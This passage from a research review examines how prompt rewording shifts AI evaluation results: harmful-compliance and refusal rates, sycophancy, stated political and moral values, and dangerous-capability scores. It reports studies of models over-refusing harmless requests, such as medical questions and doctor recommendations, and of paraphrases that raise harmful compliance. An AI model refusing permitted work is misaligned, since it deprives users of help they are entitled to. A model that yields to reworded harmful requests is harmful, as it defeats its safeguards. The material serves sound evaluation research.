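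A much larger multilingual study found no consistent direction of change. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the harmful phrases in each request with blanks, translated the remaining text, and filled the blanks with several sets of harmful terms. They call the text with blanks a template, but each template belongs to one request, whereas most evaluations use the same template for many requests. In every language, each request had a main template and two paraphrases of it.

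On 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, six of seven open models complied with harmful requests less often under the paraphrases than under the main templates, by 0.1 to 3.1 points. On 500 WildGuard requests in 44 languages, all seven complied more often under the paraphrases, by up to 3.7 points. Apertus-70B changed the most on both sets, complying less on HarmBench and more on WildGuard. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a HarmBench request is one direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly restates, while a WildGuard request is a long, deliberately misleading text whose framing a paraphrase can change.

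The pooled averages also hide differences between languages. On the HarmBench requests, paraphrasing changed a model's rate of harmful compliance by anywhere from −11.9 to +5.2 points depending on the language, though some of this variation is chance.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the tester combines the results. For the model Olmo-3.1-32B, paraphrasing lowered the pooled HarmBench rate from 13.9% to 13.3%. But in a separate comparison for each request in each language, the paraphrases had the higher rate in 3,351 cases and the main template in 2,795. A few requests with very high rates dominate the pooled figure, while the count gives every request equal weight. Both measures are valid, but the pooled rate suggests that paraphrases make the model slightly safer, and the count suggests that they make it less safe.

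The union rates from this study need particular caution. Qwen3.5-27B complied with only about 0.4% of the translated HarmBench prompts, but 42% of the requests it refused in their original form drew at least one harmful reply across roughly 870 versions. These versions differ in their harmful terms as well as their wording. With that many versions, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would produce a union rate of 58% for a model that never failed.

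### Harmless requests

Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues tested their five forms on 250 harmless requests that sound risky, and 6 to 18% changed from answered to refused under at least one other form. These rates are broadly similar to those for harmful requests, which suggests that models are generally inconsistent near the boundary between answering and refusing, not that rewording only makes them less safe. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different topics.

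*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* gives refusal rates for the much larger ParaGuard set of harmless prompts and paraphrases. Two old Llama 2 models refused about 60% of them. The other seven models refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 8.2% (OpenAI's o3). These rates come from searching the replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", so some helpful replies that contained an apology may have been counted as refusals.

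The score behind the study's "confusion rate" rises when a refused prompt differs more from the accepted prompts it is compared with, for instance in how predictable they are to the model. A high score can therefore mean that the prompts weren't close paraphrases, so the confusion rate shouldn't be read as a flip rate. It also varies widely between models with similar refusal rates. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%.

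The refusal counts limit how widely the inconsistency could spread. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts, or 4.7%, in a set of 2,000 clusters of up to six prompts each. At that same overall rate, the refusals could all lie in about 4% of the clusters, with the model refusing every version, which would make it consistently overcautious about a few subjects. They could also be spread across 25% of the clusters, with one refusal in each, so that a quarter of the subjects would trigger a refusal under one wording and an answer under the others.

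In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model had refused, searched for the most influential word in each, and replaced it with a milder synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed it by at most 2 points. Refusal rates tend to fall on a second measurement when researchers select prompts for having been refused, but this control shows that the effect was small here. Because the larger drops came from targeted changes, the 2 points are a better guide to what an arbitrary synonym does.

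The largest swings come from an audit of everyday requests for advice. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes, financial advisers and restaurants in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas (fewer for restaurants). They asked the open model gpt-oss-120b each question in nine wordings, three times each. One wording never led to a refusal in any of the five fields, while two others led to refusals 64 to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

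Each wording here is a template shared across cities, so adding another thousand cities wouldn't have narrowed the range of refusal rates. The model refused 31% of the questions about doctors on average across all nine wordings, but almost none of the individual wordings had a refusal rate close to that.

The nine wordings may not be equivalent. The model most often refused the two about which provider it would choose for a family member or trust most. A person might also be willing to list some names but hesitate to vouch for a doctor they have never met. But the model also reacted to smaller differences. In a preliminary test, telling it to name individual doctors and not practices raised refusals from 22 out of 108 to between 61 and 68. Asking for the same names as part of a formatting instruction had no such effect.

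Some of these refusals were appropriate. The model had no web search, and only 4% of the doctors it named matched a clinician in the right city, about the share expected by chance. A refusal was more useful to the person asking than an invented doctor. Scoring these harmless questions for over-refusal would give better scores to the wordings that drew the most invented names.

The effect also depended on the model. The proprietary model gpt-5.6-terra rarely refused any of the five wordings that Ibrahim and Zaki tried with it, including one of the two that gpt-oss-120b refused most. Without search, however, it named a doctor in only 67% of its replies. Ibrahim and Zaki counted refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I can't recommend", so a reply that named no doctor could still count as an answer.

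### Sycophancy and honesty

Paraphrase variance is harder to interpret in tests of sycophancy, because these tests vary some of the wording on purpose. A tester might ask what year a bridge opened and then object to the correct answer with *I don't think so* or *I'm fairly sure that's wrong*. The second objection expresses more confidence, so a model that gives way only to the second may be responding to stronger pressure rather than to an arbitrary change in wording. The same problem arises in honesty tests that give the model a reason to lie, since a reworded reason may also be a stronger one.

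To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of wording, the tester needs several sentences for each level of pressure. If results vary as much between sentences at the same level as they do between levels, the test can't support a conclusion about pressure. Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier finding about distressed users failed for this reason.

Such designs soon become expensive, and small versions provide very little evidence. Suppose a tester has three sycophancy questions, tries the same 25 rewordings on each and sends every version four times. Each rewording gets only 12 replies. If the model is sycophantic half the time, the standard error is about 14 points, so even a 20-point change could easily be chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 25 rewordings would appear to have an effect even if none did. More repeats would reduce the noise, but the results would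 still cover only three questions.

Pooling results across models can also hide the effects of rewording when scores are near the ends of the scale. Any rewording that noticeably changes the sycophancy rate will raise it for a model at 1% and lower it for a model at 99%, so the two changes may cancel out.

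## How far stated values move, and whether there is a value to measure

If a model prefers the library under one wording of the question and the swimming pool under another, a tester can average the two answers, just as for refusals. The average for refusals shows how often users can expect one. An average of stated values is harder to interpret, because a stated value is supposed to reveal something about the model beyond its answers. Sceptics argue that if the answer depends on the wording, the questionnaire creates the value, and the model may have no underlying value to measure.

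Johnson (2026) defends a version of this view in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that measuring instruments help constitute what people observe with them and that a model contains no fixed answers for a prompt to uncover. One example is LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, whose answers about family changed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

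Johnson's thesis still includes a benchmark that asks a model questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, in several paraphrases. It averages the answer probabilities across paraphrases and compares them with the answers people gave in different countries. So a sceptic can also want to average over wordings, but will describe the result as a summary of the model's responses to those prompts rather than an estimate of a hidden opinion.

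### A questionnaire without a neutral answer

Much of the early evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

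In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never chose an option, and the model that chose most often did so for only 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that made no valid choice. In 95 of them, the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. The researchers see little justification for drawing conclusions about a model's politics from the side it picks when forced to choose.

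They then tested ten minimal rewordings of the opening question on two models that usually complied with the forcing prompt, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When told to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. These positions are further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings.

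The count of 23 statements is based on ten wordings and, like a union rate, would be lower with only two. The missing neutral option also makes contradictions more likely, because a nearly undecided model has to pick a side, and the smallest possible step across the middle counts as a reversal. Röttger and colleagues recommend that testers limit their claims to how a model answers in a particular application.

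Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five larger models, using 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They didn't reword the questions in this test, so the result doesn't show how much phrasing matters.

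### Consistent answers and coherent preferences

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared each model's answers to 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The Political Compass consists largely of contested statements, which may partly explain why Röttger and colleagues found less consistency.

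Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a much stronger claim, that models develop increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, who later tested this claim, summarise the method. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as saving ten lives in one country or another, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is

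Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. If A is better by one combined standard deviation, it should choose A 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent to the extent that a single set of utilities accounts for all its choices.

The preferences stayed coherent when Mazeika and colleagues changed the phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, translated the questions into seven languages, or put unrelated text before them. This is good evidence of a stable overall pattern, but the method treats inconsistent choices as random variation, so a model could reverse many close decisions and still have coherent utilities. The result is therefore compatible with Röttger and colleagues' finding that answers to individual statements often change.

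Khan and colleagues found that some of Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate when the model could also answer that it was indifferent. If an indifferent model had to choose and did so at random, the fitted utilities would correctly come out equal. But it may break ties consistently, for instance by naming the more familiar country, and the method would then record a preference where the model would have expressed none.

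### Noise compared with the differences between models

Whether an answer is too unstable depends partly on what the tester wants to distinguish. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, built this idea into a noise-to-signal ratio. They asked 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, religion and national pride, using 30 versions of the system prompt. For each model and question, they calculated

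ratio = (deviation between runs + deviation between prompts) / deviation between models

All three are standard deviations. The deviation between models measures how far apart their average answers to that question are. If the ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the others.

Nguyen and Ahmad describe adding the two sources of noise as conservative, because it can't understate their combined size. Independent deviations normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 give 1.0, while addition gives 1.4. If the models differ by 1.2, the ratio of noise to that difference is 0.83 by the usual formula and 1.17 by addition. Addition is therefore cautious for someone deciding whether to trust a score, but it makes the case against the questionnaire look stronger.

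The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). The usual formula would give the same number or a lower one. The commercial models also always ran at their default temperatures, so their deviation between prompts already includes some run-to-run noise, which the ratio counts again.

Reliability varied widely even between closely related models. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two. A model's ratio can be high even when its answers vary little. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, even small variations would push the ratio above 1.

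Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on a cultural map, with one axis from survival to self-expression and another from traditional to secular values. Changing the system prompt's tone between neutral, friendly and combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. The same changes moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11 units.

The survey questions stayed the same, but many of the changes to the surrounding text aren't clearly paraphrases. Most testers would accept "a typical person" in place of "a typical human being". But another version has the model answer as a world citizen, who might reasonably feel less national pride. The combative version includes an instruction to answer directly and decisively, so a model that gives more extreme ratings may be following that instruction. Because the ratio combines all 30 versions, it doesn't show how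 much the harmless substitutions contributed.

One incident did involve the wording of a question. To get around a refusal, Nguyen and Ahmad had at first asked about "the role of God" instead of the survey's "How important is God". The median ratio for that question was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the original. Their wording is also vaguer, which may have made the question noisier.

### Political scores under reworded statements

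In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, then repeated it with the statements themselves reworded by translating them into German and back. They ran every version four times. Across all five models, average answers to the official and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. The correlations for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, were about 0.8.

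Despite these high correlations, some conclusions changed. On the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but on the paraphrases the difference was −0.03. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 2.5, which had shown almost no difference between the two languages, scored 1.0 to 1.9 points further to the left in Spanish on the paraphrases.

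The English paraphrases probably explain much of this. They moved the economic scores of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and any shift in the English score changes every comparison with English. A correlation can't detect a shift that all the answers share, because it would still be 1 if every answer moved half a step in the same direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the whole change to wording.

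Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, controlled the rewording more tightly by changing only the grammar. They asked four small open models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, and collected 30 replies to each version. For Gemma 3 12B, the variance from putting statements into the passive voice was 0.19, compared with 1.36 from differences between statements and 0.05 from run-to-run noise. Content mattered most, but wording accounted for about 12% of the total variance. Two versions of the same statement typically differed by 0.6 points.

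The share was only 8% for paraphrases that replaced a verb with a phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request". It was 24% for paraphrases that moved part of the sentence to the front for emphasis, such as changing *The town should build a library* to *It is a library that the town should build*. The new sentence suggests that the town will build something and should prefer the library, so part of the larger effect may come from a change in meaning.

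### Are decisions steadier than self-descriptions?

A question about a particular case gives the model more detail than a general statement about authority or markets. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, and tested 12 models and 25 physicians. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases, including many that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the options, so the objection to forcing models to take sides has much less weight here.

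To test the effect of wording, Chandak and colleagues rewrote the sentences that carried the ethical considerations, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average across three models, fewer than 9% of decisions changed at any level of rewording, compared with 3% when they sent the original text again. The share rose slightly as they changed more words, and this trend was statistically detectable but explained less than 0.3% of the variation. When they reversed the ethical content instead, 23% of decisions changed.

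The models clearly responded more to meaning than to phrasing, but most decisions stayed the same even when the ethical content was reversed. The medical facts may have determined the decision in some cases, and in others the model may have given the changed sentences too little weight. Either way, those sentences had so little influence on the decision that rewording them was unlikely to change it.

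Estimates of a model's values can also change when its decisions don't. Chandak and colleagues inferred models' priorities from labels showing which recommendation promoted patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoidance of harm or justice. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for two. The models' decisions were identical in both analyses.

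Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of rewording a prompt with that of changing the task. They asked models to choose between two countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choices differed significantly between tasks in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), and between paraphrases in three of 30. At the usual 5% level, one or two of those 30 would be significant by chance, so this is little evidence that paraphrasing had any effect.

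In this test, the task affects the answer much more than the phrasing does, though the paraphrase check covered only one model. A human writer might also pick different countries for a news article and a video script, because their audiences expect different things. Testers have to decide which uses the score is meant to cover, rather than treat this variation as measurement error.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared models' decisions with their self-descriptions. They gave ten models a standard 40-item questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble short descriptions of people. They also gave the models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, where each option reflected a different value. Across five versions of the prompt, the standard deviation of the scores was 9.3% of their average for the questionnaire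 and 2.5% for the advice questions.

The questionnaire has about four items for each of its ten values, while each value appears among the options of about 6,000 advice questions. Changes to individual answers therefore had many more chances to cancel out in the advice scores. The questionnaire prompts also differed in meaning. One asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", another asked about its reasoning patterns, and a third told it to answer like an individual reflecting on an internal state. So the gap between 9.3% and 2.5% doesn't show that a single decision is steadier than a single self-description.

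Concrete decisions are probably somewhat steadier than questionnaire answers, because the details of a case leave less for the model to guess. A fair test would measure the same values in both formats, with the same number of items and similar rewordings. Even if decisions proved steadier, they wouldn't be a more precise measure of what the questionnaire measures, since the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.32 for the models in Huang, Qin and colleagues' data. A developer who wants to know what advice users will get should therefore test the model's advice directly.

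### Answers that stay the same for the wrong reason

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that a scoring method can be perfectly stable without measuring anything, for example if it always gives every option the same probability. They compared three methods, based on the probability of the option's letter, the probability of its full text, and the text the model generates. All three gave widely varying results when the prompt style or the answer options changed. Better scoring had removed much of the apparent sensitivity in knowledge tests, but reading the generated answers didn't solve the problem for values.

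A model may also appear to have a firm opinion because it tends to agree with whatever the tester proposes. Paraphrases won't reveal this if they all propose the same thing. Suppose a model agrees 80% of the time that the town should build a library, under every paraphrase. The tester then asks whether the town should *not* build a library, and the model agrees 60% of the time, leaving 40% when it doesn't. If the tendency to agree adds the same amount to both rates of agreement, the model's support for the library is 60%, the average of 80% and 40%. The other 20 points of the original 80% come from its tendency to agree.

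Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this method to study when models think an action is justified. They described situations such as a very dry room and asked whether using a particular tool, such as a humidifier, would be wise. Most models said yes too rarely. They then asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured action. For four of 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 remained cautious after the correction. These questions weren't about values, but the same correction would work for any yes-or-no opinion question.

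Models don't always change their answer when a political statement's meaning is reversed. Huang, Padó and Weeber negated their policy statements or replaced a key term with its opposite, so a consistent model should have switched sides. Among pairs where the model had a clear leaning on both statements, each model's highest failure rate was between 14% and 27%. The larger models failed less often, but they also gave more answers close to neutral, which the researchers left out of this count.

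### What people's answers show

Wording changes people's answers too. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, many more people said that the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them. The two answers are logically equivalent, although "forbid" sounds harsher. Few would conclude from this that Americans had no attitude towards free speech.

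Some survey researchers, notably the political scientist John Zaller, argue that people often have no ready-made opinion on an issue, but hold many partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind. On this account, an answer depends partly on the question but still carries information about the person, because people hold different considerations. Sceptics who conclude that a language model has no value to measure because the wording influenced its answer overlook this possibility.

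By some measures, models are more consistent than people. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave 47 people some of the advice questions and repeated five of them with the options in a different order. The participants chose the same option 69.4% of the time.

Pollsters can also defend their questions by showing that the answers predict something else, such as how people vote. This kind of evidence is weak for models. Shen and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' stated values and their ratings of actions based on those values. But when Huang, Qin and colleagues compared the questionnaire with the advice questions, the correlation for people was 0.41, not much higher than the models' 0.32.

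A bigger difference is that people vary more than models do. When Huang, Qin and colleagues compared people's value profiles from the advice questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from strongly negative to nearly perfect. The correlations between pairs of models were all at least 0.99. A questionnaire that is equally noisy for both groups could therefore tell many people apart but not the models. It would then fail as a way to rank models, but that wouldn't show that the models lack values, because they may have very similar ones.

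Rewording questions can show whether a model has a stable tendency to favour certain answers. If "value" means only such a tendency, the evidence shows that models have some values, though mostly broad ones. Johnson could accept this and still deny that the tendency reflects a belief or commitment that exists apart from the prompts. Testing more paraphrases wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### One answer, an average or a ranking

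People who call a model's values unstable may mean that its answer to a single item changes, that its average over many items changes, or that its rank among other models changes. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others because, as with refusals, changes to single answers can cancel out and leave the average the same.

Averages have so far been stable enough for broad descriptions. On the official questionnaires, all five models tested by Levy Yeyati and colleagues were on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were on the libertarian side. All the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on their map were in the self-expression half. Finer claims are less secure, since rewording the English questionnaire could move an economic score by more than two points.

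Rankings of models can change even when average scores stay about the same, because the gaps between models may be tiny. On the English social axis, GPT-4o scored −5.28 and Mistral Large −5.35, so a slight change in either score could reverse their order. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that four or five of the ten possible pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. Conversely, if all the models shift by the same amount, every average changes but the ranking stays the same.

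A model's ranking can also stay stable while the strength of its preferences changes a lot. Trhlik and colleagues repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes and the same five writing contexts. The overall rankings correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts, partly because extreme outcomes such as nuclear war hardly changed position. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

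The researchers also calculated exchange rates, which express how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap would arise by chance, because it compares the largest and smallest of five estimates, and because a ratio becomes erratic when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. Comparing human lives with fixed sums of money reduces the second problem, but the rate still nearly doubled between contexts.

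## How far dangerous-capability scores move

Dangerous-capability tests have right answers, so there is little doubt that there is something to measure. For example, a tester can check whether a model fixed the bug in a calculator program. But a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. The tester may have written a poor prompt, or the model may have refused some questions, and many testers count a refusal as a wrong answer.

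Such errors matter because developers use these scores to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks. A model meets the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It meets Google DeepMind's if it helps enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Neither threshold includes a number, and companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a different prompt would have changed the verdict.

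### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Any wording that changes how often a model refuses can change its capability score, even if the model knows just as much as before. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions but refuses 10% of the questions at random. Its score is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If a different template raises refusals to 20%, the score falls to 64%.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation gives 80% under both templates, but only because the refusals were random. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions and refuses ten. If it couldn't have answered any of those ten, it would score 80 out of 90, or 89%. If it could have answered all ten, it would score 70 out of 90, or 78%. A tester can avoid assumptions about the refused questions by reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score plus the refusal rate. For the first template, the range is 72% to 82%.

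Refusals can make a model's raw score much lower than its accuracy on the questions it answers. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran four models on ordinary medical tests. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. Its raw score of 79.7% was the lowest of the four, but it correctly answered 96.6% of the questions it didn't refuse. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, so difficulty explains little of its low raw score.

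On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases when the prompt told it that it was a clinical decision support system. Okonkwo and colleagues then sent the refused cases with a plainer prompt that left out this role, and the model answered 104 of them. Its first diagnosis was right in 39% of those. Adding them to the original results would raise the raw score from 0.4% to about 4%. The researchers didn't resend the original prompt, so some of the change may be run-to-run noise.

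The new answers came mostly from certain groups of cases. The model answered 42 of 82 cases from one source but 2 of 624 from another, mostly cases of severe childhood metabolic disorders. The study reports these groups' refusal rates as coming from the original prompt, but the groups total 1,115 cases and 1,011 refusals, so the rates must come from the rerun. As with harmful requests, wording seems to have mattered mainly in borderline cases.

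Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong so that a model can't improve its score by declining hard questions. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tests agents on monitoring pathogens through genetic data, reports refusals separately and leaves them out of the pass rate.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves refused samples out of its scores, and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the samples. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on one of the biology tasks but refused more than half of the samples. On another task, three models refused every sample and have no score. For a threshold decision, this is better than recording a zero, which would suggest that the models lack an ability that wasn't measured.

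### Meta's six prompts

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows in unusual detail how a developer's choice of prompt affects a model's scores. The report assesses CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose weights anyone can download. For each area of risk, Meta tried several system prompts and reported the highest performance it observed. An appendix gives CWM's scores under six prompts on four biology tests.

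| Test | Lowest of six prompts | Highest of six prompts | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | 28.8% | 32.3% | 32.7% ± 5.8 |
| Virology | 20.2% | 24.0% | 23.8% ± 6.2 |
| Human pathogens | 28.9% | 34.0% | 31.2% ± 7.8 |
| Laboratory protocols | 48.6% | 53.1% | Shown only in a chart |

Run-to-run noise accounts for only part of these gaps, because the same three prompts took the top three places on all four tests. If the order were random, that would happen about once in 8,000 tries. One of the three was no system prompt, and another was a single sentence telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. The default prompt, which CWM's developers had suggested for best performance, was in the bottom three.

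The published intervals don't include variation from rewording the prompt. For the biology tests, Meta repeatedly drew a random set of questions, then a random set of runs for each question, and recalculated the average 1,000 times. The resulting interval reflects both the limited number of questions and run-to-run noise, but only for a single prompt.

The omission would matter more on a larger test. On WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, CWM scored 63.6% ± 2.2, and the three models Meta compared it with had similar margins. The biology scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.9 points across the six prompts. If WMDP-cyber were equally sensitive to the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the margin should be about ±4.0 instead of ±2.2. The same correction would widen the molecular biology margin only from ±5.8 to ±6.6, because that test has just 200 questions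 and so already has a wide margin. But Meta doesn't report the six-prompt comparison for WMDP-cyber, so that test's sensitivity is unknown.

The six prompts also give the model different instructions, so they aren't paraphrases of one another. One asks the model to act as a panel of three experts, and another has it brainstorm observations before answering. Comparing them shows how much a developer can raise or lower a score by changing the instructions. Rewording a single prompt would probably have a smaller effect.

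A score reported as "highest observed" is also not always the highest for that test. On the human pathogens test, CWM's published score is 31.2%, close to the 31.4% it scored without a system prompt, but the best prompt gave 34.0%. Meta apparently chose one setting for all the text-only biology tests. With the best prompt, CWM would have ranked above Qwen3-Coder, another open model, which scored 33.2%.

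This doesn't undermine the report's main conclusion, that CWM adds no serious risk beyond that of existing open models, because the appendix compares prompts only for CWM, and a similar search could only have raised the other models' best scores. Refusals hardly mattered, since CWM refused at most 0.12% of the questions on any multiple-choice test.

Smaller differences between models are less certain. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes gains over an earlier model on WMDP, of two points in biology and three in chemistry, as "modest but reliable". With 408 chemistry questions, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about ±4.6 points. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a prompt that suits one model better could still produce a three-point gap.

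In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the top three models on the chemistry part scored 78.2%, 77.5% and 77.0%, so only about five questions separate first place from third. Beam scored 62.4%, and a prompt effect of the size Meta found wouldn't close the gap between Beam and the top three.

### Rewording the tests themselves

Developers publish scores on private biology tests, but not how those scores change when the questions are reworded, and outsiders can't find out because the questions are secret. Some samples in *ABC-Bench* vary the prompt and others change details of the task, but the published scores combine them, so they don't show the effect of rewording alone.

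The evidence is better for cybersecurity. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, including a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute, used 16 security exercises. In each, the solver has to recover a hidden code from a program. They rewrote each program in 23 ways that kept the same solution, and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

Renaming everything in the code, the closest equivalent to a paraphrase, lowered the share of exercises the models solved from 98.0% to 97.3%. Inserting one kind of useless code or comment lowered it to between 88.5% and 97.0%. Combining all the insertions lowered it to 64.0%, and renaming everything as well lowered it to 55.7%.

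In 97.9% of all failures, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. A larger limit might therefore have restored some of the lost performance, and the larger drops don't show that the models misunderstood the rewritten programs. Honarvar and colleagues chose exercises that earlier models solved reliably. The starting success rate was 98%, so rewriting could hardly raise it, and harmless changes may affect a model more on exercises it only sometimes solves. The study changed the material the models had to analyse but not the instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording the task description.

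### Evidence from general knowledge tests

Studies of ordinary knowledge tests can fill part of this gap. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and gave them to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30% of the questions in a benchmark.

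On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, five did about the same and one did better. Average accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

If rewording only added noise, about as many models should have improved as got worse. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models had memorised some of the original questions during training. Memorisation would be a concern for WMDP too, because its questions are public. But faulty paraphrases would also lower scores, and the researchers left manual checks for future work. They take the equal average accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases as evidence of equivalence, but two equally faulty sets would give the same result.

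The rankings of models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. But average scores ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and rewording would have to be drastic to reorder models that far apart. Two models half a point apart could still easily change places, so the high correlations give less reassurance about comparisons between leading models.

This method would be harder to apply to hazardous questions. GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase only 31 of the ordinary questions, but it would probably refuse or tone down many more if they were about weapons.

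### Agents and the software around them

An agent's template includes its tools and standing instructions as well as the sentences around a task. The harness supplies all of these, so a tester who changes the harness may change them all at once.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers found that agents often handled technical faults well, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail or act differently when someone reworded the instructions. They call the findings preliminary, and the comment doesn't give the size of the effect of rewording.

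The underlying study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the formula:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

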